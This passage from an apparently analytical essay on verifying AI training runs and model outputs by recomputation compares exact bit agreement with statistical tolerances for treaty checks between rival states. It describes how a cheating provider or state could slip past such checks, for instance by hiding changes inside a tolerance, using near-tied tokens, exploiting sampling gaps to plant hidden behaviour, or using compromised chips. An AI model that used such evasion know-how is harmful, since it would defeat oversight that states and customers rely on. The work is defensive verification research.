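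DiFR's main weakness is that it averages evidence over thousands of tokens. It can expose a company that saves money by running a cheaper model on every request, but it is poorly suited to finding one altered word in one answer, especially if the provider makes the change where two words are nearly tied and an honest provider's machine might have produced the same word.

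## What changes when the two parties are rivals

TAO and DiFR let a customer check a company's work. Two rival states that had agreed on rules for training AI models would face a harder version of the same problem. One state, the prover, would declare a training run and save checkpoints of the model at regular intervals. The other, the verifier, would pick a few segments of the run at random, recompute them on its own chips and compare the results. States do not do this yet, but several proposals depend on it.

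### Proposals that rely on recomputation

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that governments monitor the chips used for large training runs so that countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how recomputation would be used in such checks. Data centre operators would keep a registry with everything needed to repeat a run, and a data centre that both sides trust would rerun small parts of it. The verifier would then add up the confirmed workloads and check that too little chip time remained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of rerunning as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop.

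Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine recomputation with power meters and other sensors. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also want a data centre that both sides have verified. They think states could check compliance with rules on AI data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run among the claims that states may need to verify. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, rules based on how much computing a training run uses currently rely on developers' own reports.

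Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider numerical differences manageable. In their view, the two sides can either eliminate each source of variation or model it statistically, and neither approach requires much new research. Their evidence is better for running a model than for training one. They list six obstacles to repeating a model's answers exactly, with a remedy for each, but for training they mainly cite a few experiments in which hardware randomness was small compared with the signs of a violation. Climate modelling gives reason for more caution, because CESM's developers also knew the possible sources of difference and still needed months to explain one failure.

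### Whose machine sets the standard

In climate modelling, one team chooses the reference configuration and the others accept it. CESM's reference happened to come from a machine without fused multiply-adds, which put newer machines that had them at a disadvantage. A rival would have no reason to accept a reference chosen this way. If a prover's output had to match the verifier's bit for bit, an honest prover with different chips would always fail. *EigenAI* reports that outputs were identical in every test on GPUs of the same type, but in no test between A100s and H100s.

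The two states could instead build an ensemble from runs on both sides' hardware, much as CESM's developers combined runs from three compilers. But they would disagree about which runs to include. The prover benefits from a wide accepted range, so it has a reason to contribute machines or software with unusually large errors, and the verifier has a reason to exclude them. Even with no opposing party, Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude one software package to keep DiFR's accepted range narrow.

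An agreed list of permitted chips and software would help, provided the states measured how much results differ across them under joint supervision and set limits on those differences before the training run began. Updating the limits later, as Yao and colleagues suggest for unfamiliar machines, would mean loosening them once the states knew who had gone over.

Another solution is to have no reference machine. SixTrack's results matched because correct rounding permits only one answer, and two states could likewise specify the arithmetic they expect. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that performs the common operations of neural networks in the same order on any hardware. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train OPEN-1B. They explain that all machines must behave like the least capable one, so NVIDIA's GPUs must turn extremely small numbers into zero if Apple's do. However, RepOps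 is proprietary, and each state would want to inspect such a library before relying on it.

The verifier may not trust the chips either. The easiest way to repeat a run is to use the same kind of chip as the prover, but if the prover's industry made that chip, it might contain a hidden function that falsifies the check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware, or that the verifier imitate the prover's chip in software. One expert they interviewed warned that imitating a chip takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

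### Secret code and data

CESM's developers can read the whole program they are checking, and Donaghy and colleagues published OPEN-1B's training data, code and saved states. Governments would not allow this kind of access to their most advanced models. Scher and Thiergart write that a model's code and weights could become some of a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state believes that revealing enough to prove its compliance makes it less secure.

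The usual answer is a data centre that both parties guard. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the chips, while the prover supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building. At the strictest setting, the only output is whether the prover complied.

A single yes or no is enough if the results match, but nobody can diagnose a mismatch from it. To explain CESM's failure on Mira, investigators had to compare the model's internal variables on two machines, and a prover would want to prevent exactly that kind of comparison. Secrecy therefore makes harmless numerical differences much more troublesome. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest releasing more information if necessary, perhaps a few kilobytes, but warn that even this could leak algorithms or small amounts of data.

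Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace recomputation. The prover would prove mathematically that it had carried out the declared calculation, without revealing the weights or data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that, according to recent analyses, such proofs are promising but impractical for the largest models. Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the proofs work only if the calculation is deterministic, so they do not remove the rounding problem either.

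### Changes chosen to pass

Error rates in climate testing may not hold when someone has designed a change to pass. The power figures for E3SM's nightly test come from changes that its developers picked to measure it, so they are weak evidence of how well it would catch a prover who knows how the test works and looks for a change that it misses. When CESM's researchers designed two serious faults to escape their nine-step test, it almost never caught them.

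*SciCheck* (2026) describes a check on training that shows how much room a tolerance can leave. The trainer first commits to its records, and a random draw then decides which segments to check. For each segment, the checker starts from the saved weights w, repeats the same steps on the same data and arrives at new weights ŵ. If the trainer declared the weights w′, the error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

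The error is the distance between the two results, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. The checker accepts the run if the largest error is below a tolerance δ. To set δ, the checker repeats segments of its own training run and adds a margin to the largest error it finds.

The trainer cannot inflate a tolerance that comes from the checker's own runs, which is a clear advantage. But the tolerance still describes accidents. Suppose honest errors are around 0.1% and δ is 0.3%. Any result within 0.3% passes, whatever caused the difference. Honest rounding errors point in different directions and mostly cancel, so over 10,000 segments they might add up to a tenth of the movement in one segment. A cautious verifier has to assume that deliberate errors do not cancel, in which case they could add up to the movement in 30 segments. (Both figures ignore how later training would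 enlarge or shrink the errors.)

Repeating the check does not help (*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, 2026). More reruns let a verifier measure the difference more precisely, but the rule still accepts every difference below the threshold.

Rivals therefore need limits that hold in the worst case, not just for typical errors. For neural networks, such limits are often very loose, as TAO's are. The rivals could also pay experts to try to beat the test before the agreement takes effect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend this, and suggest keeping some details of the checks secret so a prover cannot prepare for them. But a prover may not trust checks it cannot examine.

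Random sampling is also more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of the records are false. OPEN-1B's training took 80,957 steps. If only ten were false, 3,200 checks would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one. That is a serious weakness if a few data points are enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to cover every step between them, but a verifier working alone would have to repeat the whole run to do the same.

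### After a failed check

When a volunteer's computer returned bad SixTrack results, McIntosh wrote to its owner, who answered his questions. More than ten people worked together to explain CESM's failure on Mira. In both cases, everyone involved wanted to find the cause. Between rivals, a prover who has cheated wants the investigation to fail, and an honest prover may suspect that the verifier is using the investigation to collect secrets.

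The two states therefore need to agree on a procedure before anything goes wrong. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose steps of increasing severity. The verifier would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It could then check more samples from the suspicious part of the run, and later ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.

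The number of attempts also has to be set in advance. Otherwise, in a borderline case like CESM on Mira, a prover could repeat the test until it passed, and a hostile verifier could repeat it until it failed.

More samples can show that a difference is real, but not what caused it. CESM's many failures on Cheyenne all had the same innocent cause. Narrowing the dispute to one operation, as TAO does, is more useful because a third party can then judge that operation without seeing the rest of the model.

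Narrowing the dispute is easiest when results must match exactly, since the two sides can look for the first number that differs. Tolerances are less clear-cut. In the procedure from *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, each challenger reruns a step several times and compares the median difference with the limit, so two honest challengers can reach opposite verdicts on the same step.

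### The price of a wrong verdict

A false alarm in E3SM's nightly tests wastes some of a developer's time. Between rival states, a false alarm could shut down data centres or end the agreement, and a missed violation could leave the state that obeyed the rules at a strategic disadvantage. Loosening the test would reduce false alarms but miss more violations.

The error rates would also have to be far lower than in climate science. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, which TAO's trials could not rule out, 3,200 checks of an honest prover would produce almost ten false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the rate would have to be about three in a million per check. Showing this by experiment would take about a million checks of honest provers without a false alarm.

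If both sides carry out the same operations in the same order, rounding can't cause false alarms, but faulty hardware still can. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers during an earlier run on 32,000 GPUs, and hardware caused 78% of them. Some faults corrupt data without stopping the program. To find them, the engineers run the same training steps several times and look for saved states that differ from the rest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite studies that found at most 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, a three-month run on 100,000 chips would have six or seven errors.

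An honest prover could repeat parts of its own run and report such errors before the verifier drew its sample. If it blamed the hardware only after failing a check, the verifier would have little reason to believe it. The states could also agree that a first mismatch leads only to more sampling, which does little harm if the prover turns out to be innocent. An equivalence test would shift more of the burden of proof to the prover.

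### The case for exact agreement

If results have to match bit for bit, the states don't need to negotiate how much they may differ, and the prover can't exploit that allowance. They need to compare only a hash of each result, a few dozen characters that reveal practically nothing about the weights. Cankaya notes that a hash of one set of numbers from the model's last layer can serve as a fingerprint of the whole calculation leading up to them.

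Exact agreement may also cost less than people expect. Cankaya ran language models with ordinary software on NVIDIA GPUs and got identical bits every time, as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's weights
- the software versions
- how the GPUs divided the work
- the number of texts processed together

The only exceptions came from a few operations that add numbers in the order they arrive. A prover that records these five things can therefore run its models at full speed.

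The verifier doesn't need the same GPU as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a four-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. *Hawkeye* does the same for matrix multiplications. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 average-length texts a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would take at least 30 server processors. Checking ten times as many texts, each much longer, would take nearly 3,000. Rounding even helps the verifier, because a prover that used different chips or software from those it declared would usually get different bits.

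These results cover running a model, not training it. Training also includes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, and some programs for this step add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. OPEN-1B shows that training can be reproducible on different types of hardware, but only with a large loss of speed. Donaghy and colleagues measured this loss by comparing how many tokens per second they could process with each method.

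| Method | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |

The reported slowdown of about five times comes from comparing reproducible 8-bit training with ordinary 16-bit training on 48 GPUs. At equal precision, the reproducible version was about nine times slower on 48 GPUs and twelve times slower on eight. The 8-bit version is faster because it multiplies matrices of whole numbers, which the GPU's matrix units can do without rounding differences. Few states would accept even a fivefold slowdown for their most important models.

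Exact agreement adds much less overhead if both sides use the same type of chip. Cankaya cites a report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek claims that deterministic operations added little overhead for its V4 models. According to *CRIUgpu* (2025), the training program Megatron-LM is meant to produce identical saved states whenever the hardware and software are the same. This approach would suit a verifier who trusts the type of chip the prover uses.

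Another option is to run trained models entirely in whole numbers, which gives the same bits even on different hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) describes such a system. According to the paper, repeating the whole calculation takes as much computing as the original, so a verifier who wants to save computing still has to rely on samples.

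### The case for tolerances

A tolerance lets each side keep its own arithmetic. The prover can use the fastest software available and does not have to reveal every setting that affects rounding. Yao and colleagues stress that TAO works with chips from different manufacturers and needs no trusted hardware. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever a verifier has to accept more than one combination of hardware and software.

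The verifier can use chips from its own industry, which may be the only ones it trusts. Comparing different chips can also reveal a fault that two copies of the same chip would share.

Someone has to choose the limit, and the two states want different ones. The prover can also exploit whatever differences the limit allows. Cankaya argues that statistical checks can restrict how much information a prover hides in unexplained numerical differences, but cannot reduce it to zero. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for recomputation strict enough to reduce the capacity of hidden channels to below 0.01%.

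*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) offers a compromise in which the trainer calculates with extra precision and records how it rounded the results, and an auditor with a different GPU follows that record to get the same bits. The two parties don't need to share an order of operations, but the method takes extra computing and storage. A rival would also have to confirm that every recorded decision was nearly a tie between rounding up and rounding down.

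A verifier could also combine the two approaches by repeating a segment exactly on the prover's type of chip, then repeating it within a tolerance on its own chip. The first check leaves no room for small changes but depends on a chip that the verifier may not trust. The second limits how far a hidden function in that chip could have shifted the result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest a similar comparison across several kinds of hardware. With random sampling, the extra computation needed to check each segment twice should be manageable.

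### Short segments from a shared state

Tolerances can work for training only if the two sides compare short segments. Differences carry over from one training step to the next, so if the verifier repeated a whole run on different chips, no tolerance could separate rounding from a violation.

Restarting from a checkpoint resets the difference between two runs to zero. DiFR does something similar with the provider's text, and FESOM2's developers did so with individual routines, which let them set very tight limits. How short a segment has to be depends on how fast differences grow in the program. CESM's runs diverged within ten time steps, but the two states would have to measure the growth in their own training runs.

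Short climate tests can miss slow effects, such as a change deep in the soil. This is less of a problem for AI training, because a training run consists entirely of its steps. If every segment is correct and starts from exactly the state in which the previous one ended, the whole run is correct. The parties can check that these states match without a tolerance, because each starting state is a copy of a saved one and must have the same hash. But checking the segments themselves within a tolerance still allows small errors to add up, and checking only a sample leaves most segments unchecked. Segments that each look right may therefore not come from one genuine run, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues want further tests of the complete record.

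The prover has to store a state for the start of every segment the verifier might choose. Donaghy and colleagues saved one every 100 steps, about 810 in total. If a state contains three 32-bit numbers for each weight (the weight itself and two used to calculate its next adjustment), each state takes up about 19 gigabytes and the whole set about 16 terabytes. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 saved states would need 12 petabytes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues quote a storage price of $90 for two terabytes. At that price, 12 petabytes would cost about $540,000, which is little compared with the cost of training such a model.

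Saving states less often reduces storage but makes each check longer. At the speeds in the table, one step of OPEN-1B would take about 15 minutes on a single GPU, and a segment of 100 steps about a day. Donaghy and colleagues also computed a hash after every step, which took six seconds each time and made training about a fifth slower. They expect to remove nearly all of this slowdown by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

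Disclosure is a bigger problem than storage. To repeat even one step, the verifier's machine needs the model's complete weights, the training code and the data for that step. A state saved near the end of training is practically the finished model. Checking fewer or shorter segments therefore reduces computation but does little to protect the prover's secrets, whose protection depends on the security of the shared data centre.

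The longer the prover keeps these files, the more time a thief has to steal them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest storing data from a model's users for perhaps only a few days, or keeping only a random sample of it. The states could treat training records the same way if the verifier drew its sample soon after each part of the run, as in *SciCheck*, and the prover then deleted the rest. But nobody could then recheck a deleted segment that later looked suspicious.
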